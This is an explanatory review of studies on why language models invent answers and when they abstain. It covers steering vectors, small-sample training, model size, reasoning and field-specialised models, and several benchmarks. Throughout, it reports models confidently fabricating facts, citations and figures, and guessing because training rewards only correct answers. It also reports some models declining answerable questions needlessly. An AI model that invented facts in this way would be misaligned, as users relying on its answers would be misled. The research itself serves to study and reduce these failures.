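Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, come closer to that case because they include questions about things a model can't know. At each layer, a model represents a question as a long list of numbers, 2,560 of them in Qwen3-4B, the main model in the study. The team wrote pairs of questions that differ in one name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. They averaged the lists for 64 questions about fictional things, subtracted the average for the 64 matching real ones, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. The result is the abstention direction, *r*. To intervene, they replaced the model's internal state *x* while it was answering:

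new *x* = *x* + *m* × *r*

Qwen3-4B abstained more often on new questions about fictional things with *m* at 16 in the middle layers, and less often with *m* at −16. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the model. At twice that strength, more than 10% of replies broke down into repetition or similar faults.

Adding the direction also made the model decline more questions about real things. The direction works like a general control on how often the model answers, and does not by itself make the model better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly.

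The team found similar directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests, which partly overlap with the direction for missing knowledge. In one test, they subtracted the harmful-request direction while Qwen3-4B answered a question about who played Susie Trenton, a nonexistent character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unaltered model wrote that it didn't recall her and asked for clarification, but the altered one stated that Emily Lacey, an invented actress, played her. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests might therefore also make it invent more, although one example and a modest overlap don't establish that this happens in practice.

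The evidence covers only Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and the team built the test questions in the same way as the pairs that defined the direction. A fictional title is also easier to spot as a warning sign than a missing number about a familiar fuel.

### Changing restraint without adding facts

If restraint is separate from knowledge, a little training should be enough to change it. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models on a single arithmetic problem. The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the rate for the first sixteen is missing. A frozen copy of the model also received an instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. Training moved the working model's word-by-word probabilities closer to the copy's, without giving the working model that instruction. It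 lasted ten updates, with 32 attempts at the problem in each.

The 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate on unanswerable test questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Abstention also improved in history and graduate-level science. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem and trained on that version, abstention did not improve (45.8%).

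A single training example about a payphone call can't have taught the model history, so the training must have changed how the model used knowledge it already had. Two further checks support this. Before training, the model identified the missing information in its written reasoning for nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but in 42.7% of those cases it gave an answer anyway. After training, it did so in 4.5%. Li and Gu also built a detector that uses the original model's internal activity to distinguish complete problems from incomplete ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 on the trained one, so the signal had hardly changed.

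This is the most direct support for the view, but it covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and mostly problems with a missing premise. Li and Gu expect the method to fail on subtle factual errors if the model has no internal sign of uncertainty. A confidently wrong heating value may well be such an error.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that restraint is a fixed trait of a model. Moon told 12 versions of small open-weight models to abstain unless they were more than 75% likely to be right, and they abstained on 20% of general-knowledge questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average to 91%. A single sentence in the prompt can therefore affect abstention more than the differences between many models do. Training still has some effect, because with the same sentence, abstention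 among eight other models ranged from 40% for Phi-4 to 98% for OLMo 2 32B.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 7B to decide when to abstain, using about 2,300 trivia questions. The training caused no measurable loss of knowledge, since the model was slightly more accurate than before when told never to abstain. But the restraint it learned was crude and fragile. With a stated threshold of 75%, it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%.

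OLMo had not clearly learned where its own knowledge ended, either. A version trained on another model's record of right and wrong answers was about as good at choosing which questions to decline, which suggests that OLMo had learned which questions are hard in general. Qwen2.5 7B did better when trained on its own record than on another model's, so at least some models can learn the more useful kind of restraint, which is to decline questions they themselves can't answer. That restraint depends on knowledge, because a model needs some sign of which answers it knows in order to decline the right questions.

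## Whether larger, longer-reasoning or field-trained models invent less

If models invent because they lack knowledge, larger models and those with extra training in a field should invent less. If they invent because training rewards guessing, reasoning models rewarded only for right answers should guess more. If developers train models separately to hold back when unsure, invention should depend mainly on how a model was trained and should not rise or fall steadily with its size.

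In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily tuned models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Those models are now several generations old, and later studies have found no consistent effect of size.

### Comparing sizes within a family

The fairest comparison is between models of different sizes from one family, since they share a developer and usually much of their training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1. The team collected more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. In one, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state its weight. Averaged over 20 sets of questions, the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined, hedged or pointed out the problem about equally often.

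The average combines some opposite trends. The models that solved more arithmetic problems also abstained more when a problem lacked information. But on questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models abstained less, presumably because a model that has learned the old answer well is more likely to repeat it. The study could also have missed small effects, because its grader, Llama 3.1 8B, matched human labels only 88% of the time.

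Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, found larger differences with questions about things that don't exist. They built 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, then discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". They asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it arose. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply abstained, and every other reply counted as a hallucination. Because denying that the concept exists counts as abstaining and no other answer can be right, the hallucination rate is the same whether it is calculated over all questions or only those not answered correctly.

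The table shows hallucination rates on two samples of about 1,000 concepts each, averaged over the four kinds of question. The names belong to invented events, creative works and places.

| Model | Invented terms | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 13% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 10% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 5% |
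| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 21% |

Qwen 3 models hallucinated less on invented names as their size increased up to 14 billion parameters. This fits the missing-knowledge view, since a model that has learned more real terms may be better at detecting an unfamiliar one. But the 32-billion-parameter version hallucinated about as often as the smallest, and the larger Llama model did much worse than the smaller one.

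The larger Llama's extra errors came mostly from questions that take the concept's existence for granted. When Jung and Gonen asked directly whether an invented term exists, the 70-billion-parameter model failed to abstain 11% of the time, slightly less than the smaller model's 14%. When they asked where an invented event or work was located, the larger model gave an answer 36% of the time, compared with 4% for the smaller one. Because the larger model could often recognise a fake when asked directly, its errors on the location questions look more like a failure to hold back an answer than a lack of knowledge.

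The two Llama models differ in release (3.1 and 3.3) as well as size, which weakens the comparison. Some of the smaller models' low rates may also reflect a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen found that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most on invented concepts, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. They ran this check only on mostly small models, and did not include Qwen 3 14B, Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B. The two largest models may therefore be worse at spotting fakes, or just more willing to answer any question.

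Google's hosted models do not improve steadily. Averaged over terms and names, Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on 27% of questions and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23%. Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinated on 16%, but its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did so on 21%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both answerable and unanswerable questions, so their results show whether a larger model is better at telling them apart or just more cautious. The table gives the unmodified models' rates, based on the first-word margin and averaged over three sets of questions. The last column shows how often a model, given one question of each kind, leans more towards answering the answerable one. Chance would be 50%.

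| Family and sizes | Answered the unanswerable | Abstained needlessly | Ranked a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4B to 9B | 34% to 11% | 27% to 45% | 76% to 82% |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 12B | 41% to 26% | 25% to 16% | 75% to 88% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 32% to 21% | 39% to 46% | 72% to 81% |
| Phi-4, 4B to 14B | 32% to 16% | 21% to 37% | 81% to 86% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 24% to 36% | 29% to 9% | 82% to 88% |

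In every family except Ministral, the larger of the two models answered fewer unanswerable questions. The paper's experiments on boosting parts of a model give slightly different rates before any boost, but the difference between the larger and smaller model has the same direction in each of the five families. With the boost set to 1, which changes nothing, the smaller Qwen answered 38.0% of unanswerable questions and the larger 12.7%, while the smaller Ministral answered 25.2% and the larger 38.0%.

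The larger model ranked pairs better in every family, so it had a better internal signal of which questions it could answer. Gemma was the only family in which the larger model made fewer errors of both kinds. The larger Qwen, Llama and Phi models refused many more questions they should have answered, while the larger Ministral answered more readily. Size seems to improve the signal, but post-training most likely sets how much evidence a model needs before it answers.

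How often Ministral answered questions it should have declined also depended on the type of question. On questions that nobody can answer, such as unsolved problems, the larger and smaller versions gave answers about equally often, at 34% and 37%. The larger version did worse on questions about a supplied passage that lacked the answer. On one of the two sets of such questions, it answered 52% of the time, compared with 28% for the smaller version.

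Larger models don't consistently do better either. On the SelfAware question set, the three Gemma 3 models improved with size, correctly deciding whether to answer in 64%, 71% and 75% of cases, with the largest at 27 billion parameters. But the Qwen 3.5 models scored 64% at 4 billion parameters, 54% at 9 billion and 62% at 35 billion.

These studies mostly use questions without answers. AA-Omniscience is closer to ordinary technical work, because its questions have answers that an expert would know. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters among open-weight models, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. Two Nemotron models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, had higher net scores than other models of similar or larger size. Among hosted models, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of questions correctly but had a hallucination rate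 of 26%, compared with 81% for the much more accurate GPT-5.

### Very small models that decline almost everything

Some of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience belong to models with only one or two billion parameters. In early September, OpenBMB's MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%.

The model achieves this by rarely answering. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) attributes its net score of −1 to its declining the vast majority of questions. A hallucination rate of 1% and a net score of −1 imply that it answers no more than about 1% of the questions correctly and declines roughly 98%.

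Most models of this size do the opposite. Qwen3.5 0.8B has a net score of −89, and Exaone 4.0 1.2B has −83. OpenBMB's MiniCPM-V 4.6, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored −85, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described as typical for models with fewer than two billion parameters. A score of −85 means at least 85 wrong answers per 100 questions and at most about 7 right ones. Compared with MiniCPM-V 4.6, MiniCPM5-1B therefore gives at least 83 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and at most about 7 fewer right ones. The two models come from the same laboratory, are about the same size, and appeared weeks apart, so neither size nor knowledge can explain the difference.

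According to *MiniCPM5 1B*, the notes published with the model, OpenBMB used reinforcement learning on several kinds of data, including two sets of general-knowledge questions, partly to make the model more reliable. This training may have taught the model to decline to answer.

A user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked whether the 1% was a mistake, because it put the model ahead of the leading systems. OpenBMB replied that the figure was not necessarily wrong, but that a small model can get it by often refusing to answer. The laboratory advised reading the figure alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered, and had chosen not to advertise the result.

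OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, is less extreme. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempts 29% of the questions and gets 8% right. Its hallucination rate is 22% and its net score is −12, so it answers about 20 of every 100 questions incorrectly. Qwen3.5 9B gets twice as many right, 16%, but its net score is −53, so it answers about 69 of every 100 incorrectly.

MiniCPM5-2B has a low hallucination rate but a high selective risk. It usually declines when it doesn't know the answer, but when it does answer, it is wrong about 70% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher hallucination rate, about 57%, but only about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. An answer from MiniCPM5-2B is therefore much less trustworthy than one from Fable.

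Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) announced LFM3-1.7B, the model with the 8% hallucination rate, on 27 October. Its accuracy is probably low too. If it answers about 8% of questions correctly, like MiniCPM5-2B, it would give about 7 wrong answers per 100 questions and decline about 85, so nearly half of its answers would be wrong.

A model with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate is of little use as a reference work, but Jackson and colleagues suggest it may suit a system that passes difficult questions to outside tools. If the model abstains when asked for the heating value of coke, for example, the system can look it up.

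### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Calderon and colleagues found that these steps can help GPT-5 and Gemini 3 recall facts. But developers often train reasoning with rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is right, and Gao and colleagues found that such rewards can eliminate abstention in small models.

The clearest evidence that reasoning training does harm comes from models of 2024 and early 2025. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions that called for abstention, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions with missing information, although s1.1 was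 more accurate than Qwen 2.5 32B on the answerable questions in those subjects. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, a series of open models with a saved version from each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from worked examples and human preferences, then fell after the last stage, which rewarded correct, automatically checkable answers. This timing supports the rewarded-guessing view, since the last stage changed the reward but not the model's size. The exception was questions whose context lacked a key detail. On these, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage, possibly because the worked examples seldom included such questions.

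Longer reasoning did not reliably increase abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at five points between 512 and 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With more reasoning, accuracy rose, but abstention stayed level on one set of incomplete arithmetic problems and fell on another. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning effort users can adjust. The models' written reasoning expressed more uncertainty than their final replies, so they sometimes noted a problem and then answered anyway. Li and Gu later found the same behaviour in Qwen3.

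Results from 2026 suggest that this harm is avoidable. Jung and Gonen conclude from two models that reasoning models hallucinate more on invented concepts. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output hallucinated on 47% of the questions, averaged over terms and names. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did so on 49% at low reasoning effort and 36% at medium effort. But the study did not test an otherwise identical non-reasoning version of either model, and Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, hallucinated on 71%. The two reasoning models' high rates could therefore come from other parts of their training.

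The fall from 49% to 36% is also uncertain, because at medium effort gpt-oss-20b often reached its length limit before giving a final answer, and Jung and Gonen calculated the rate only from finished replies. The true improvement may be smaller if the unfinished replies were mostly about the concepts hardest for the model. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that more reasoning makes this model invent more.

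Like the larger Llama, gpt-oss-20b did much better when asked directly whether a term exists. At medium reasoning effort, it failed to abstain on 2% of such questions about invented terms, compared with 41% of questions about what the terms mean. A user who doubts an unfamiliar term may therefore do better to ask first whether it exists.

Some developers have made reasoning models that give fewer wrong answers. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* reproduces Liquid AI's comparison of two models with 8 billion parameters each. According to the comparison, the newer model's gains come from reasoning, more pre-training and extensive reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%, but its hallucination rate fell from 93% to 37%, which cut wrong answers from about 86 to 33 per 100 questions. Because all three changes were made together, the comparison can't show which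 one mattered most. Not every Liquid AI reasoning model of the same generation did as well. The much smaller LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking scored −83, according to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, so it must give at least 83 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Reasoning effort seems to have a small effect among the strongest current models. In December, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.2 at three effort settings.

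| Effort setting | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | about 13 |
| Xhigh | 78% | 65 | about 13 |
| Max | 79% | 67 | about 12 |

More reasoning effort produced slightly more right answers without adding wrong ones. But all three settings allow a lot of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with very little.

Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, may be more likely to guess when it reasons more. Its hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort, but Artificial Analysis reported 11% when it announced the model's results in October. This comparison assumes that the October figure was for a higher setting, which seems likely.

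### Training in a field

Jung and Gonen tested whether extra training in medicine or law makes a model invent less in that field. They compared three specialised models with the general models they were built from, using about 1,000 invented terms for each field, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "contempt bonis". On the missing-knowledge view, the specialised models should invent less, because they were trained on more of the relevant literature and should detect when a term isn't part of it.

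| Field | General model | Rate | Specialised model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90% | MedGemma 4B | 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B v0.1 | 67% | BioMistral 7B | 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B v0.1 | 64% | SaulLM 7B | 90% |

Google's MedGemma was the only field-trained model that hallucinated less than its general counterpart, and it still hallucinated on nearly half of the questions. The legal model SaulLM hallucinated much more than the model it was built on. BioMistral and SaulLM both date from 2024 and build on a general model from 2023, so their results are little evidence of what a developer could achieve now. They do show that more exposure to a field's vocabulary is not enough to stop a model from making things up.

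One possible explanation is that specialised training weakens restraint. If every question in the training material has an answer, the model learns to answer but not to decline. In Moon's experiments with OLMo, a short change to the prompt undid most of the restraint the model had learned, which suggests that restraint can be fragile. Jung and Gonen did not test this explanation, and the three pairs differ in too many ways to show whether it is correct.

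Some of the invented terms may also unfairly penalise a model with specialist knowledge. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list because the phrase did not appear in the document collection. But levamisole is a real drug, and a doctor would probably take the phrase to mean a skin inflammation caused by it. A medical model that gave this explanation would presumably be marked as hallucinating, while a general model that had never encountered the drug might decline to explain the term. The two people who rated how plausible the terms looked were fluent English speakers, not necessarily doctors or lawyers. Jung and Gonen checked a sample of their concepts with a web search, which flagged 4.6% as real. Removing those did not change their findings, but a search for the exact phrase would miss some terms that an expert could reasonably interpret.

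MedGemma may improve on Gemma because it is better at recognising fake medical terms, or just because it abstains more often on all terms. Jung and Gonen did not measure how often it declines to explain real terms, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

The results matter for specialised work because models respond to invented concepts much as they do to rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real concepts, but at only 0.31 with those for common ones. A model that explains a nonexistent disease is therefore likely to attempt questions about a very rare one, where it may be wrong. But abstaining on a rare disease isn't always right, since the model may be able to answer correctly.

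A model with a low rate on this test may still invent things in its replies. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that the judge had classed as abstentions and found false information in 11, usually about a related concept. For example, a model may correctly state that it knows of no such disease and then describe a similar one inaccurately.

### What a parameter count predicts

A model's size is a fairly good guide to how many questions it can answer correctly, but a poor guide to whether it will invent answers to the rest or abstain. In Jung and Gonen's samples, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 71% of the questions, compared with 15% for its slightly smaller predecessor, Gemma 2 9B, and about 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The five Qwen 3 models ranged only from 7% to 21%, although the largest is 19 times the size of the smallest.

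Qwen3.5 9B gets 16% of AA-Omniscience questions right and gives wrong answers to about 82% of the others, or about 69 wrong answers per 100 questions. Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, as in Li's results, and the larger model still gave wrong answers to 82% of the questions it didn't get right. Accuracy would double to 32%, and wrong answers would fall by about 13 per 100 questions, to about 56. But Liquid AI's retraining removed about 53 wrong answers per 100 questions with no increase in size.

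For a user choosing a model to run on their own hardware, the largest model that fits will probably give the most right answers, but not necessarily the fewest invented ones. The choice also depends on how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, which only testing can show.

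## Which specialised questions draw invented answers

Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the question. A specialised question can defeat a model in at least four ways:

- The fact is real but obscure, such as the authors of a paper with only six citations.
- The question concerns something that does not exist, such as an article that a law does not contain.
- A list of options omits the true answer.
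- The question demands an exact figure or code, so a near miss is wrong.

EHQ-3000 showed that models know some obscure facts, so a model that abstains on an obscure question may withhold a correct answer. That risk is absent when the thing asked about does not exist or none of the options is correct.

### Long answers that must cite sources

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tests models in conversations that call for obscure facts and exact details. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims.

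Outside programming, a judge model picks out claims, opens the cited sources and checks that each source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. One such claim was that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The cited SimpleQA paper is real, but the questions are meant to have answers that don't change. In programming, a whole reply fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

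| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |

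All of these models date from 2025. Outside programming, the rates are shares of the claims that the judge could check, so abstentions don't affect them. A true statement fails if the cited source supports only part of it, so these rates don't mean that most of what the models wrote was false. On the research questions, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had a reference that did not exist or had wrong details, and 83.9% had a source that did not fully support them. Web search cut these figures to 7.0% and 29.5%. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge matched human reviewers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

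Lawyers and litigants run into the same problem. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Checking only that the authority exists would miss those errors.

In law, medicine and research, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies to research questions reappeared later, so other causes may also contribute, such as follow-up questions that ask for finer detail. In programming the rate fell, apparently because the conversations narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

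### Obscure facts and things that do not exist

These rates don't show whether models readily make things up or just find obscure details hard to get right. Fan and colleagues therefore wrote 350 short questions. Of these, 100 are about real but little-known items, half of them artworks from local galleries and half papers with fewer than 50 citations. Another 100 use the same templates for artworks and papers that do not exist. For example, a model might have to give the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, or name the gallery that represents the nonexistent "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". The other 150 are about very obscure or invented facts in history, geography and science.

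Models abstained more often on the invented artworks and papers, and hallucinated more often on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item usually has no consistent trace in the training text, so the model recognises it as unfamiliar. A real but little-known item has often left some trace, which gives the model some chance of guessing correctly. If training rewards right answers, as Kalai and colleagues argue, it encourages the model to guess.

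Fan and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Testing it would require counting how often each item appears in a model's training text, or looking for the trace inside the model. Some invented titles may also simply sound invented.

This result and Jung and Gonen's finding in *PHANTOMBENCH* that models behave similarly on invented and rare concepts can both be true. A model that abstains more than other models on invented concepts can also abstain more than them on rare ones, even if every model abstains more often on invented concepts.

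Some older evidence fits the hypothesis less well. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted answers from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, by how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. For the least viewed subjects, 5% of the answers were right, 94% were errors unconnected to the model's knowledge of the subject, and 1% were errors that drew on that knowledge. For the most viewed subjects, the figures were 52%, 34% and 14%. If faint knowledge of a subject led models to guess, more of the errors about obscure subjects should draw on that knowledge. Models might instead guess merely because a name is familiar, which this comparison would not detect.

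Models make fewer errors on questions that involve famous scientists, though. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes questions that asked models to choose between scientists. In all eight settings that used only names, models made fewer errors when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%. For a GPT model at its high setting, the error rate fell from 10.9% to 5.1%.

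Models are much worse at recognising that something does not exist when they know little about the field. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is widely discussed online, and on Saudi Arabia's newer data protection law. The models had to name the article that covers a given matter, but could reply that no such article exists or that they were unsure.

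On direct questions about the GDPR, the models named the right article 94–100% of the time. On the Saudi law, they named the right article 7–40% of the time and a wrong article 60–77% of the time. Guessing can't explain the gap, because the Saudi law has 43 articles and the GDPR has 99, so a random guess is more likely to be right for the Saudi law. The language of the question made little difference.

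Alrajeh also asked trap questions, which no article of the relevant law answers. The models correctly declined to answer 89% of the traps about the GDPR but only 50% of those about the Saudi law. One type of trap asks which article sets a deadline, such as 72 hours for reporting a data breach, when the deadline appears only in the regulations that implement the law. The models named an article in six of nine such cases. To recognise that a law lacks a provision, a model needs fairly complete knowledge of the law's contents.

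For questions that the Saudi law does answer, 40% of the wrong citations fell within three articles of the right one, compared with about 14% for wrong articles picked at random. The models' answers therefore probably reflected roughly where a topic sits in the law, which fits the suggestion that models guess from traces. But Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned replies, with just 55 from Gemini, because of usage limits on the free services, and some of the subgroups are tiny.

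A question can also contain a false assumption, such as the claim that Article 20 of the GDPR covers breach notification (it covers moving personal data between services). Alrajeh's models accepted such assumptions 19% of the time and rejected them 63.5% of the time. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) found that many legal AI systems with access to documents accept false assumptions and build answers on them, though GPT-5 performed well.

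### When the right option is missing

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight models on two versions of 194 multiple-choice questions based on research papers about the Arctic. Each question has four substantive options and a fifth, "I abstain from answering". In one version, one of the four options is right. In the other, a wrong option replaces it and nothing else changes. Each model answered both versions of every question three times at high reasoning effort, for 9,312 responses in total.

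A false abstention means abstaining when the right option is present, and a false commitment means picking any substantive option when the right one is absent. The last two columns are estimates from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | False abstention | False commitment | Right, option present | Wrong, option present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 98.5% | ~52% | ~48% |
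| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 97.9% | ~57% | ~42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 91.4% | ~57% | ~37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 89.7% | ~56% | ~38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 53.1% | ~45% | ~19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 52.5% | ~40% | ~19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 49.0% | ~31% | ~21% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 25.9% | ~34% | ~3% |

Models with few false commitments mostly avoided them by abstaining often on all questions. Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear only for Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and Astra (11.1 points).

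When the right option was present and Astra chose to answer, it was right about nine times in ten, so it seems to have been good at selecting questions it could handle. It abstained more often when the right option was missing. If all those extra abstentions came from questions it would otherwise have got right, it abstained on only about a third of those questions and picked a wrong option on the rest. By the same calculation, Fable 5.1 abstained on about a quarter and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol on about 3%. Models may often choose the option that looks best without first working out what the answer should be.

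The questions may contain errors, because models wrote and checked them and no Arctic scientist reviewed even a sample. If an option marked wrong is in fact defensible, choosing it still counts as a false commitment.

Demir ran a similar experiment on American law on a much larger scale. Each of the 5,314 questions shows a passage from a court opinion that cites an earlier case. The model must pick the holding, which is the legal point the court cites that case for, from five options. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. A sixth option states that none of the listed holdings is right. The percentages of right and wrong picks come from the published totals.

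| Model | Option missing: picked a holding | Option present: right | Option present: wrong | Option present: chose "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | ~61% | ~13% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | ~86% | ~10% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | ~71% | ~22% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | ~67% | ~25% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | ~75% | ~22% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | ~74% | ~24% | 2.6% |
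| GPT-4o mini | 85.6% | ~66% | ~31% | 2.1% |

Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked the fewest wrong holdings but rejected about a quarter of the questions that had a right one. Gemini did nearly as well on the altered questions and rejected far fewer questions that had a right holding, so caution does not have to reduce usefulness as much as the Arctic results suggest.

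Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested in both studies. It recognised a missing answer 62% of the time in law but abstained on only 10% of the Arctic questions without a right option. The legal passage contains evidence against the wrong holdings, while the Arctic questions depend on recall of the research. The wording of the extra option probably matters too. A model can choose "None of these" with confidence because it is a claim about the options, whereas "I abstain" suggests a lack of knowledge.

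### When only an exact figure will do

Hung (June 2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, asked four open-weight models for national statistics, such as how many AI publications a country produced in a given year. The study covers 2,990 combinations of country, statistic and year. Hung put each combination to every model in three wordings, for 35,880 queries in total. In the basic wording, Hung asked for a specific number "if the information is available to you". A program sorted the replies into five categories.

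| Category | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified accuracy | A figure within 10% of the database value | 27.4% |
| Confident fabrication | A figure outside that range, with apparent confidence | 71.8% |
| Honest refusal | An admission that the model doesn't know the value | under 0.1% |
| Qualitative hedging | A description or comparison without a figure | 0.4% |
| Misattribution | An answer about another country, year or statistic | 0.5% |

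The models almost never refused, even though they had at least some invitation to withhold a figure. By Artificial Analysis's definition, their hallucination rate would be about 99%.

It is much less certain that 71.8% of the replies were fabricated, and the figure is best read as the share of wrong answers. The program measures how far a number is from the database value, which does not show where the model got it. For coke, whose heating value is 24.8, the rule would class 27.0 as verified and 28.0 as fabricated. A model might also recall the previous year's figure, or another organisation's count of the same thing, which would be an error but not an invention. A number ten times too large is much more likely to be an invention, but the program puts it in the same category as a near miss.

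Some statistics are also harder to get within 10% than others. Only 1.8% of replies were accurate on the computing power used to train a country's AI models and the number of parameters in those models. These figures can be enormous, and a reply could have the right order of magnitude and still be off by more than 10%. Accuracy was highest, at 42.2%, on regulation, which includes the yes-or-no question of whether a country has published a national AI strategy.

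Models answered accurately in 35.1% of replies about Africa, compared with 24.4% for Europe. This is puzzling because, on the missing-knowledge view, models should do worst on countries that their training text seldom covers. Hung suggests that a 10% margin favours small numbers, and compares an answer of 40 when the truth is 44 with an answer of 12,000 when it is 15,000. These errors are 9% and 20%, so the example does not show that size matters. Hung's better explanation is that the database has figures for the hardest statistics, such as computing power, almost only for a few rich countries.

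The share of replies with wrong figures also varied by model, from 61.2% for Mistral Large 3 to 85.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. Asking how a country compared with its regional average reduced the share from 75.9% to 67.0%, which is still high enough that users have to look the number up.

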